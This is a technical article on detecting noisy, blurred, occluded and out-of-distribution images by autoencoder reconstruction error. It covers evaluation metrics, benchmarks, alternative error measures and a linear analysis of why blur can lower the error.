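# Detecting corrupted and out-of-distribution images by autoencoder reconstruction error

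## Corrupted inputs, autoencoders and how a detector is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The list has a thousand labels for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and compare many classifiers. The network labels every picture, even one damaged by sensor noise, camera shake or mud on the lens.

Reconstruction-error detection adds a second network, an autoencoder, to check the classifier's inputs. The autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code alone. Engineers train it only on clean images, meaning undamaged images like those the classifier learned from. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set amount, the detector flags the original, and the operator can discard the classifier's label, take another picture or ask a person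 to look. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), the method suits railways, where labelled records of faults are scarce, because training needs no examples of damage.

### Why the classifier needs a separate alarm

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes. A network with the classes "dog" and "cat" therefore has to divide the whole probability between dog and cat, even if the input is pure static. RBC Borealis, the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, describes the premise that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data as a closed-world assumption. In one of its examples, a bird species classifier in use may receive blurry photographs, photographs without a bird, or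 an extreme close-up of a wing.

One remedy is to distrust a label when the classifier's confidence, its highest class probability, is low, but this works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* with a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ImageNet photographs damaged in 16 ways at five strengths. They measured the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. For the median damaged version of the dataset the error was 0.102, so confidence and accuracy differed by about ten percentage points; for the worst quarter of versions it was 0.164 or more. Temperature scaling, a common correction that rescales the classifier's outputs by one constant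 fitted on clean images, reduced these figures only to 0.072 and 0.129. In a smaller experiment, most of the digit classifiers they tested gave high-confidence answers to pictures from a dataset that contained no digits.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks on 19 types of damage. The three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin) behaved as in 2019, with a calibration error that rose steadily with the severity of the damage. In three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, the error fell instead. These networks are underconfident on clean photographs, and damage raises their confidence relative to their accuracy, so the two errors partly cancel. Correcting EVA's underconfidence beforehand by temperature scaling left its calibration error at the highest severity 0.034 higher than without the correction. After ConvNeXt and BEiT were retrained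 on photographs of skin lesions, their calibration got worse as accuracy fell, as in the older designs. Confidence is therefore a usable warning for some networks on some data, and a detector that does not rely on the classifier's own probabilities is still useful.

### Damaged images and unfamiliar ones

A picture can differ from the training images in two ways. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize dogs and cats from sharp daylight photographs, including one of a dog on a lawn. If the same dog is photographed at dusk, the camera's amplifier covers the picture in grain. Nearly every pixel value changes, but "dog" is still the right label. If a fox is photographed on the same lawn in daylight, the background, light and sharpness are all ordinary, but neither label is right.

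The grainy dog is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution P(X) of images changes but P(Y|X), the rule that assigns a label Y to an image X, does not. The fox is a case of *semantic shift*, in which a class appears that was absent from training. The notation and the fox example come from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, and a grainy image of a fox shows both. *Corruption* is covariate shift in which something degrades the pixels, such as noise, blur or an object in front of the lens. A new painting style or an unusual viewpoint is also covariate shift, but it does not degrade the image. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution of the training images, whether through covariate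 shift, semantic shift or both. Otherwise it is *in-distribution*.

The definition of covariate shift fits poorly when corruption is extreme. With enough grain, the dog disappears, and no rule can recover the label from the image. *SwordBench* (2026), a test suite for methods that edit a network's internal representations, leaves out the harshest level of a standard corruption benchmark because the damage often hides the object.

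In much of the literature on OOD detection, a detector is supposed to accept damaged images, so published results need careful reading here. *COOkeD* (2025) counts an image as OOD only if its class is new, and treats the grainy dog as in-distribution on the grounds that a good classifier should cope with it. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) has a "full-spectrum" setting in which the ideal detector accepts the grainy dog and flags the fox, so a perfect corruption detector would be penalised there. From here on, flagging a corrupted image counts as a success.

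Detectors often respond to damage whether or not their designers want them to. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors designed to detect new classes relied heavily on covariate shift, and rejected familiar classes whose appearance had changed. It also found that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics could detect covariate-shifted images almost perfectly. This result is encouraging because it suggests that many changes of appearance leave easily measured traces. It also sets an awkward standard for autoencoders, which are much more complex than that model.

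### ImageNet-C, the standard set of corruptions

Most experiments on corrupted photographs use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption, in four groups, to ImageNet's validation photographs, which are set aside from training. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

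| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light); shot noise (from the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (coloured specks, as bit errors produce) |
| Blur | defocus; frosted glass; camera motion; zoom |
| Weather | snow; frost on the lens; fog; brightness |
| Digital | contrast; elastic stretching of small regions; pixelation; JPEG compression |

The severities run, in their words, "from negligible to pulverizing", so an average over all five mixes pictures that look fine to a person with pictures a person could hardly make out. Every file is a lightly compressed JPEG, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. Snow and frost hide parts of the scene, but none of the 15 types places a solid patch over the object, so researchers who want to study occlusion proper have to make their own images.

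Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the set to measure how much accuracy classifiers lose, and they ask researchers not to train on the 15 types, because testing a network on corruptions it was trained on shows little about how it would handle new ones. For tuning, they supply four extra types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. Studies that report 19 corruptions, as Hekler and colleagues do, combine the 15 types with these four. Smaller editions include CIFAR-10-C, which corrupts the small images of the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. To test a detector on any of these sets, researchers give it both the clean originals and the corrupted copies and check whether the copies score higher.

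### How an autoencoder works

An autoencoder consists of two networks in series. The *encoder* E takes an image x, represented as a long list of pixel values, and returns a much shorter list, the *latent code* z = E(x). The *decoder* D takes the code and returns a full-size image, x̂ = D(z). The space of all possible codes is the *latent space*. The *bottleneck* is the narrowest layer, located between the two networks, and its width is the number of values in the code. For example, images in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and an autoencoder for them may have a bottleneck of eight values.

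Training adjusts both networks to minimize ||x − D(E(x))||², the sum of the squared pixel differences between the original and rebuilt images, averaged over the clean training images. Eight numbers cannot hold 784 arbitrary pixel values, so the encoder has to use them for whatever varies most among the training images, perhaps the slant or thickness of the stroke, and the decoder has to fill in the rest from regularities that all the training images share. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) points out that the pair could learn to copy if the bottleneck were as wide as the image. A network that copies everything rebuilds damaged images as accurately as clean ones.

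After training, the same quantity becomes the detector's score:

s(x) = ||x − D(E(x))||²

This is the *reconstruction error* in its basic form. Some software divides it by the number of pixels or takes its square root. Neither step changes the ranking of images of the same size, so the detector flags the same images if the threshold is converted the same way.

Consider an invented example in which each image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the clean images are small patches of nearly even grey. With a bottleneck of one value, a sensible encoder takes the average brightness, and the decoder gives all four pixels that value. The clean patch (0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.50) is encoded as 0.50 and rebuilt as (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50). Its score is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. Suppose noise changes the patch to (0.62, 0.38, 0.55, 0.45). The average is still 0.50, so the rebuilt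 patch is the same, but the score is now 0.0338, about forty times as high. The score rises because the single code value can't store the noise, so the noise is missing from the rebuilt patch and remains when the two patches are subtracted.

In the same small example, reconstruction error fails to detect a change in brightness. Brightening the clean patch to (0.92, 0.88, 0.90, 0.90) makes the decoder output 0.90 for every pixel, so the score is again 0.0008. If the training patches had codes between 0.3 and 0.6, the brightened patch's code is far outside that range, even though the error is unchanged. Some detectors therefore measure how unusual the code is, alone or together with the error.

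Many detectors use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. Its encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, usually a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ for each latent dimension. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for departing from a fixed distribution called the *prior*, normally a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For these bell curves it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the dimensions, so a dimension with σ = 1 adds 0 to the penalty if μ = 0 and 4.5 if μ = 3. The penalty pushes the codes of the training images into one region around the origin, with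 few gaps. A VAE therefore gives two candidate scores for each image, its reconstruction error and its distance from the prior.

### The assumption behind the score

The method depends on two claims, which RBC Borealis separates. The first is that the autoencoder will reconstruct in-distribution images well, and the second is that it will reconstruct out-of-distribution images badly. Training optimizes only for the first, because the loss is computed only on clean images. The second, when it holds, is a by-product of the narrow bottleneck.

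The assumption that an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs with higher error does not always hold. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can rebuild some inputs perfectly even though they lie far from all its training data. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, also call the assumption not generally reliable. With photographs, some corruptions even lower the error by making the image easier to rebuild.

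*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook result that the best possible score for an image x is the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), where p_in is the probability density of in-distribution inputs and p_out is the density of the inputs to be caught. By a theorem of Neyman and Pearson from 1933, no other score catches a larger share of the unwanted inputs at any given rate of false alarms. Because p_out depends on the type of corruption, the ideal detector for fog differs from the ideal detector for impulse noise. An autoencoder trained only on clean images has no information about p_out, so its reconstruction error can stand in for the ratio only for corruptions that happen to push an image away from what the decoder can produce.

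### From a score to a flag

The detector flags an image if its score is above a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using only clean images. They compute scores for, say, 1,000 clean images that were not used in training, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the 950th as the threshold. Fifty of these images score above it, so the detector will flag about 5% of clean images in use. This percentage is the *false-alarm rate*, which engineers choose in advance. The *catch rate*, the share of corrupted images that score above the threshold, depends on the damage, so engineers cannot choose it.

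The held-out images matter because a network usually rebuilds its training images slightly better than new ones, so a threshold set from training scores is too low and flags more clean images than planned. DataEval's *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection Tutorial*, a worked example for a Python package, sets its threshold this way. It trains an autoencoder on 2,000 MNIST digits and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of those digits' scores. The detector then flags 87.3% of a set of digits shifted sideways or up and down, which measures its catch rate at that threshold. It also flags 1% of the training digits, but the choice of percentile guarantees that figure, so it doesn't estimate how many new, undamaged digits the detector would flag.

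The number of held-out images also affects how accurately a threshold sets the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 images and a threshold at the 95th percentile, the true rate will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%. At the 99th percentile, only ten images lie above the threshold, and the typical error is 0.3 points, almost a third of the intended 1% rate.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers comparing detectors often want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. The most common is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half.

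Suppose five clean images score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and four corrupted images score 3, 6, 7 and 9. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one clean and one corrupted image. The corrupted score of 3 is higher than two of the clean scores, 6 and 7 are each higher than four, and 9 is higher than all five. The corrupted image therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

The name comes from a graph of the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold drops. In the example, each clean image that ends up above the threshold extends the curve to the right by one fifth of the graph's width, and the curve's height at that step is the share of corrupted images already caught. The five heights are ¼, ¾, ¾, 1 and 1. Their average is the area under the curve, which is again 0.75.

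An AUROC of 1 means that every corrupted image scores higher than every clean one, and random scores would give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that corrupted images tend to score lower than clean ones, so a detector that flags high scores does worse than chance. This can happen with reconstruction error.

AUROC reflects only the order of the scores. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this limitation with hypothetical detectors that all have a perfect AUROC. In one, a wide gap separates the clean scores from the others, so almost any threshold works, while in another the two groups nearly touch, so a slightly misplaced threshold gives poor results.

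*FPR95* describes performance at one fixed threshold. In the convention used from here on, the threshold accepts 95% of clean images, and FPR95 is the share of corrupted or OOD images that the detector still accepts. Lower is better. An FPR95 of 0.30 means that the detector catches 70% of corrupted or OOD images while raising false alarms on 5% of clean ones. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", where "positive" means clean, as in *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark. Other researchers call the anomalies positive. For example, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses nearly the same name for the share of clean inputs that set off an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both versions in the literature, as well as papers that do not specify which one they use.

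The two are different quantities. In the nine-image example, a threshold of 5.5 accepts four of the five clean images and misses one of the four corrupted ones. A threshold low enough to catch all four corrupted images, such as 2.5, falsely flags three of the five clean ones. Fixing the threshold on clean images also keeps it the same for every kind of damage, which a working system needs because nobody knows which kind will come next. A threshold set to catch 95% of the anomalies changes with every test set.

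When a detector uses one threshold for all test sets, its miss rate can vary between sets far more than its AUROC does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that works from a classifier's confidence, with its threshold fixed so that it flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. It missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and 50.9% of those from SVHN, a set of house numbers. The corresponding AUROC values were 0.991 and 0.899.

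### How rare corruption spoils the flags

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common corrupted images are. That frequency matters to the person who has to respond to the flags because it affects *precision*, the share of flagged images that are corrupted. A flag on a corrupted image counts as correct even if the classifier labelled that image correctly.

If 100 of 10,000 images are corrupted, a detector that catches 90% of the corrupted images and falsely flags 5% of the clean ones will flag 90 corrupted images and 495 clean ones. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 585, or 15%, even though these rates correspond to an FPR95 of 0.10, a good result by the standards of the field.

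In general, if π is the share of corrupted images, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

If half the images were corrupted, as in many test sets, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) equates ignoring precision's dependence on prevalence with the base-rate fallacy, which psychologists described decades ago, and notes that summaries based on the ROC curve do not depend on prevalence. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a real example with detectors of AI-generated pictures. At a prevalence of 1%, a single detector would have a precision of 57% and an ensemble of several detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate was more than nine times as high.

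A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but in practice it also lets more corrupted images through. If the detector in the example could keep its catch rate at 90% while its false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the false flags would drop from 495 to 99 and precision would rise to 48%. To reach 90% precision with the same 90 catches, it could raise only ten false flags among the 9,900 clean images, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, only about one of 1,000 held-out clean images would score above the threshold, so an engineer would need many thousands of clean images to set the threshold.

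## Pixel error on noisy, blurred and occluded images

Pixel reconstruction error separates noisy photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, but it can rank blurred photographs as cleaner than sharp ones. A short calculation with a linear autoencoder explains both results and suggests why comparing the input with its reconstruction in a different way may not fix the problem with blur.

### Squared and absolute error

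The basic score is the squared error Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², summed over the pixels i. A common alternative is the absolute error Σ|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|. If the reconstruction is off by 0.5 at one pixel and exact elsewhere, the squared error is 0.25 and the absolute error is 0.5. If it is instead off by 0.1 at each of 25 pixels, the squared error is still 0.25, but the absolute error is 2.5. Squared error therefore gives relatively more weight than absolute error to a small, conspicuous defect such as a bright speck, and relatively less to faint damage spread over the whole image.

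*DOODLER* (Kent, 2021) scored images by the mean squared error of a VAE. The differences between original and rebuilt pixels roughly followed a bell curve, so the mean of their squares should roughly follow a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two parameters. An engineer could fit this curve to a few hundred clean scores and read off the threshold for a very low false-alarm rate, which would otherwise take many thousands of clean images. But such a threshold lies far out in the tail, where a fitted curve is least reliable.

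Both errors treat every pixel separately. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders*, describe two consequences. If the decoder puts an edge slightly out of place, the pixels along it have large errors even though the object has no defect. If a defect is about as bright as the material around it, the error stays small even when the decoder has visibly removed the defect.

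### Structural similarity

Bergmann and colleagues replaced the pixel difference with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two images. Let p and q be the same window, say 11 × 11 pixels, in the original and the rebuilt image. Their means are μₚ and μ_q, their variances σₚ² and σ_q², and their covariance σₚ_q. With the three parts of the index weighted equally,

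SSIM(p, q) = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / ((μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂))

The constants c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.03 prevent division by very small numbers. The formula multiplies comparisons of brightness, contrast and structure, where structure means whether light and dark pixels are in the same places. Identical windows give 1, and the lowest possible value is −1. A detector slides the window over the image and uses 1 − SSIM as the error.

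If a striped window has the values (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) and the decoder brightens it to (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 0.16. The error is the same if the decoder swaps the light and dark stripes, giving (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4). SSIM is 0.95 for the brightened window and 0.20 for the swapped one, so it is far more sensitive to the change of pattern.

On microscope images of nanofibres, switching from squared error to SSIM raised the AUROC for detecting defective pixels within an image from 0.688 to 0.966. On woven fabric, SSIM revealed a low-contrast cut that squared error missed, while both found metal pins, which differ strongly in brightness from the cloth. Bergmann and colleagues also trained the autoencoder with SSIM, so the gain does not come from the score alone. Shrinking the bottleneck from 500 latent values to 50 lowered the nanofibre AUROC to 0.848.

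### Perceptual distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a network trained to classify photographs computes from the two images. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) developed it from 484,000 human judgments. In the main test, people saw an image patch and two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original.

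The computation, as *E-LPIPS* (2019) sets it out, passes both images through the network and takes the features at each position (h, w) of several layers l. It scales each feature vector to length 1, multiplies each feature by a weight fitted to the human judgments, and averages the squared differences over positions:

LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ||wₗ ⊙ (fₗ,ₕ𝓌 − f̂ₗ,ₕ𝓌)||²

Here Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because every feature vector has length 1, the score depends on the pattern of activations at a position, not their overall strength. *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) points out that the formula is an ordinary squared error between two long lists of weighted features.

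In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), scoring a VAE's reconstructions with LPIPS generally detected OOD images better than scoring them with squared error, even when the VAE had been trained with squared error. Training with LPIPS improved detection further. The VAE trained with squared error produced blurry reconstructions of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which left little difference for a score to measure.

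LPIPS will not solve the problem with blur if the decoder reproduces smooth inputs accurately. The detector compares a blurred image with a reconstruction of that same blurred image, and if the reconstruction is accurate, the two are close under squared error, SSIM and LPIPS alike. Zhang and colleagues note that blurring changes an image a great deal to the human eye and only a little in squared error, but their comparison is with the sharp original, which a detector in use does not have.

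### Reconstruction probability

A VAE allows a score that takes the model's own uncertainty into account. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, compute it in three steps:

1. The detector draws several latent codes from the distribution that the encoder returns for the image.
2. For each code, the decoder returns a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ for every pixel, instead of one rebuilt value.
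3. The detector calculates how probable the original image is under each of these predictions and averages the results. It flags the image if the average is low.

For bell-curve predictions, the negative logarithm of the probability for one code is

Σ [(xᵢ − mᵢ)² / 2vᵢ + ½ ln(2πvᵢ)]

The first term is the sum over pixels of the squared error divided by twice the predicted variance. An error of 0.1 adds 2 to the sum where the decoder predicts a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 0.125 where it predicts 0.2. Small errors therefore raise the score more in areas where the decoder predicts low variance, such as a plain background, than in foliage or hair. If the decoder uses the same fixed variance everywhere, the score ranks images by their squared error, averaged over the draws.

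An and Cho report better detection than with ordinary autoencoders and principal components in tests on handwritten digits and network intrusions. They also argue that a probability makes thresholds more objective, because 1% means the same for any data. This argument is weak for photographs because pixel values are continuous, so the decoder outputs a probability density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the number of pixels. The threshold still has to be set using clean images. Bergmann and colleagues tested the score on their defects with six draws per image, but the draws hardly differed and the result was no better than with a plain autoencoder.

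### What damage does to a linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder has no nonlinear steps, so its error can be worked out exactly. Subtract the average training image from every picture, and let x be the resulting list of n pixel values. Training with squared error leads the autoencoder to project x onto the d directions in which the training images vary most. If P is the matrix that carries out this projection and I is the identity matrix, the rebuilt image is Px and the score is

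s(x) = ||(I − P)x||²

Damage changes x to x + δ. Multiplying out the square gives

s(x + δ) = s(x) + 2xᵀ(I − P)δ + ||(I − P)δ||²

The last term measures the part of the damage the autoencoder cannot reconstruct, and it is never negative. The middle term depends on how the damage lines up with the fine detail the autoencoder already loses from the clean image. It can be positive or negative, and it determines how blur and occlusion change the error.

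**Noise.** Suppose δ is white noise, with an independent value of mean 0 and variance σ² at every pixel. The middle term is then zero on average. The noise spreads evenly over all n directions, and the autoencoder discards n − d of them, so the expected error rises by

σ²(n − d)

For a digit image with n = 784 pixels, a bottleneck of d = 16 and σ = 0.1, the increase is 0.01 × 768 = 7.68. This is about 0.0098 per pixel, nearly all of the noise variance of 0.01. With Gaussian noise, the last term varies little from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2(n − d)) = 0.39. A noisy copy will almost always score higher than its original, but whether it scores higher than other clean images depends on how much scores vary among clean images. The formula assumes that pixel values can go below black and above white. Image files cut them off at those limits, so the real increase is smaller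 for digits on a black background.

**Blur.** The effect of blur depends on which directions P keeps. *Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that for natural photographs these are roughly the low spatial frequencies, or coarse patterns of light and dark, because they account for most of the variation between photographs. A linear autoencoder trained on such photographs acts as a low-pass filter, keeping coarse structure and discarding fine detail.

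Uniform blur lowers the score because it removes detail that the autoencoder could not have rebuilt anyway. It multiplies each frequency component by a factor b between 0 and 1, and b is close to 0 for fine detail. A component of amplitude a that the autoencoder discards adds a² to the error of the clean image but only b²a² after blurring. With b = 0.3, 91% of that error disappears. In the expansion above, the middle term is −2(1 − b)a² and the last term is (1 − b)²a², so their sum is always negative.

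Blur can raise the error if the training images are all alike. Suppose every clean image is a multiple, positive or negative, of the sharp bar (0, 1, 0, 0), and P keeps only that direction. The clean bar has an error of 0. If the bar is blurred to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), P maps it to (0, 0.5, 0, 0), and the error is 0.125. A detector trained on one kind of printed label might catch blur this way, but a detector for varied photographs would have a much weaker signal.

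An opaque occluding patch removes the error from the detail it hides, but adds error from its own texture and from its sharp border, which a low-pass filter cannot reproduce. For example, the border of a plain grey patch of 20 × 20 pixels might add 1.6 to the error. If the patch covers grass with an error of 0.01 per pixel, it removes 4.0, so the score falls by 2.4. If it covers sky with an error of 0.0005 per pixel, it removes only 0.2, so the score rises by 1.4. The amount of hidden detail grows with the patch's area, while the border grows only with its perimeter, so a large plain patch over a busy scene is the most likely to lower the score. A strongly patterned patch is the most likely to raise it.

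Image compressors provide a check on the calculation with nonlinear networks. Lieberman and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to another set of photographs, then compressed them with neural compressors (autoencoders with an extra coding step) and with older methods such as JPEG. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error when pixel values are between 0 and 1, so an increase of ten decibels (dB) means a tenth of the error.

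Reconstruction quality for clean photographs was about 28 to 42 dB, depending on how strongly the method compressed them. Photographs with glass blur reached about 48 dB, higher than any clean ones. With shot noise, quality was in the low 20s at the mildest severity and never above 14 dB at the harshest. Snow is obvious to a person, but it left the range almost unchanged at 22 to 40 dB because it mostly affects coarse structure. The JPEG codec showed the same pattern, so the higher quality on blurred images is not specific to neural networks.

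### A test on high-quality photographs

In September 2026, Yamaç and colleagues tested reconstruction error directly as a detector of damaged photographs. They trained a plain autoencoder on 8,693 clean, high-quality pictures from four public collections. Its latent code has 75% as many values as the image, so the bottleneck is very wide. For comparison, they used the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion without further training. That network is about 100 times as large, but its code has only about 2% as many values as the image.

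The test covered 16 settings. For noise, the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25, on a scale of 0 to 255, to 24 photographs. For realistic motion blur, they used 200 video frames from the REDS dataset at five blur strengths and 200 from the GoPro dataset, and compared the GoPro frames with two sets of clean pictures. The remaining settings were five collections of rainy pictures and three groups of underwater pictures.

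| Damage | Settings | Plain autoencoder, AUROC | VAE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Blur | 7 | 0.568 | 0.133 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.440 | 0.791 |
| Underwater | 3 | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| Average of all settings | 16 | 0.504 | 0.452 |

On average, both detectors performed at about chance level or worse. Two models that the same researchers trained to reject damaged copies averaged 0.929 and 0.941, so the damage was detectable from the photographs.

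The linear formula predicts the noise results well. An autoencoder that keeps 75% of the directions should leave a quarter of the noise variance in the error, for a PSNR of 26.2 dB. The measured value was 26.49 dB, compared with 57.15 dB for the clean originals. For the VAE, adding 98% of the noise variance to its usual error on clean images gives 19.3 dB, and the measured value was 18.86 dB.

Still, the near-perfect scores come from a single setting, with 24 pictures and one fairly strong level of noise. According to the same formula, noise a fifth as strong would raise the VAE's average error by only about 17%, which differences between clean photographs could easily hide. The plain autoencoder's error would still be about 50 times its error on clean pictures, because it reconstructs those so accurately.

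**Blur.** The VAE's AUROC on the REDS frames was 0.355 at the mildest blur and fell steadily to 0.035 at the strongest. It was below 0.5 because the VAE reconstructed blurred frames better than clean ones. Reconstruction quality rose from 27.59 dB on the clean frames to 37.01 dB on the most blurred, so the squared error shrank to about a ninth.

Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's training, which pulls its codes towards a fixed prior and so favours coarse content. The linear calculation suggests that the narrow bottleneck alone would be enough to cause it. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the VAE also differs from the plain autoencoder in size and training data.

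The plain autoencoder failed on blur for another reason. It rebuilt the clean REDS frames at 63.04 dB and the most blurred ones at 62.72 dB. Both errors are less than a fifth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so the network was copying its input almost exactly, and the remaining error carried little information about blur. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 on REDS with no clear trend.

The VAE detected rain better than blur, which is unsurprising because a narrow bottleneck loses the thin bright streaks that rain adds. Its AUROC was 0.747 on a collection with light rain and 0.905 on one with heavy rain. The plain autoencoder scored 0.471 and 0.820 on the same collections, but only 0.203 on another rain collection.

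These results are harder to interpret than those for noise and REDS blur, where each damaged picture had its own clean version in the test. The rainy and underwater pictures were compared with unrelated crops from DIV8K, a collection of very high-resolution photographs, so the results probably partly reflect differences between the collections. For the same 200 blurred GoPro frames, the plain autoencoder's AUROC was 0.411 against their own sharp versions and 0.162 against DIV8K. The least degraded group of underwater pictures also had the lowest AUROC for both networks (0.163 and 0.292), which would be odd if the water were what lowered the error.

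### Correcting for complexity

In all these cases, the score depends on both how unusual an image is and how hard it is to reconstruct. Experiments with *AEROBLADE* (2024), a method for detecting AI-generated images, showed the second effect on undamaged images. The error on patches of real photographs rose with their complexity and was lowest in single-colour areas.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves a related result for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. For an ideal denoiser of the training distribution, the average error on OOD images minus the average error on in-distribution images is the sum of two parts. The first is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, even with an ideal denoiser for each. The second measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. If the OOD images are easy enough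 to denoise, the first part outweighs the second, and the OOD images have the lower average error. Better training cannot prevent this, because the denoiser in the proof is already optimal.

An engineer could correct for the effect of image complexity on reconstruction error. This would involve measuring the complexity of each clean image, for example by its compressed file size, fitting a curve that predicts error from complexity, and scoring new images by how far their error lies above the curve. *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) proposed a VAE score for the same problem.

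This correction may not detect blur. Blurring lowers both the error and the complexity, so a blurred photograph may land back on the curve. The AUROC would then rise from far below 0.5 to about 0.5, so the scores would no longer be reversed, but detection would be no better than chance. In the extreme case of the linear model, where the autoencoder is a pure low-pass filter, the error measures only the amount of fine detail, and correcting for fine detail leaves no signal. Noise would also become harder to detect, because it makes the compressed file larger and so raises the error that the curve predicts.

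Particle physics offers some evidence that correcting for a simple measure of complexity is not enough. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) used images of jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. Jets from top quarks light up more pixels on average than ordinary jets, and the error rose strongly with the number of lit pixels. An autoencoder trained only on top-quark jets rebuilt ordinary jets better, although they were the anomalies. This remained true when both kinds of jet had the same number of lit pixels, so correcting for that number would still have left the anomalies with the lower error. None of these studies ran a comparable test on blurred photographs, and complexity correction remains unproven there.

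### Flagging unusually low errors

A second remedy is to treat very low errors as suspicious too. The detector flags an image if its score is below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th percentile of clean scores, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. It catches slightly fewer noisy images than a detector that flags only high scores, because that detector can set its threshold at the 95th percentile for the same false-alarm rate.

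Yamaç and colleagues did not test the two-sided rule, but their results suggest it could help the VAE detect strong blur. Reversing the VAE's score would raise its AUROC on the strongest REDS blur from 0.035 to 0.965. If clean and blurred scores both followed bell curves of equal width, the two-sided rule would catch about 73% of the most blurred frames, 41% at the middle strength and 8% at the mildest. These rough estimates apply only to the VAE. For the plain autoencoder on REDS, blurred frames tended to score slightly higher than clean ones, so a low threshold would add false alarms and catch few blurred frames.

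Some unfamiliar images have reconstruction errors in the middle of the normal range, so an upper and a lower threshold will both miss them. For example, Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten zeros and found other digits whose error was lower than that of about half the zeros.

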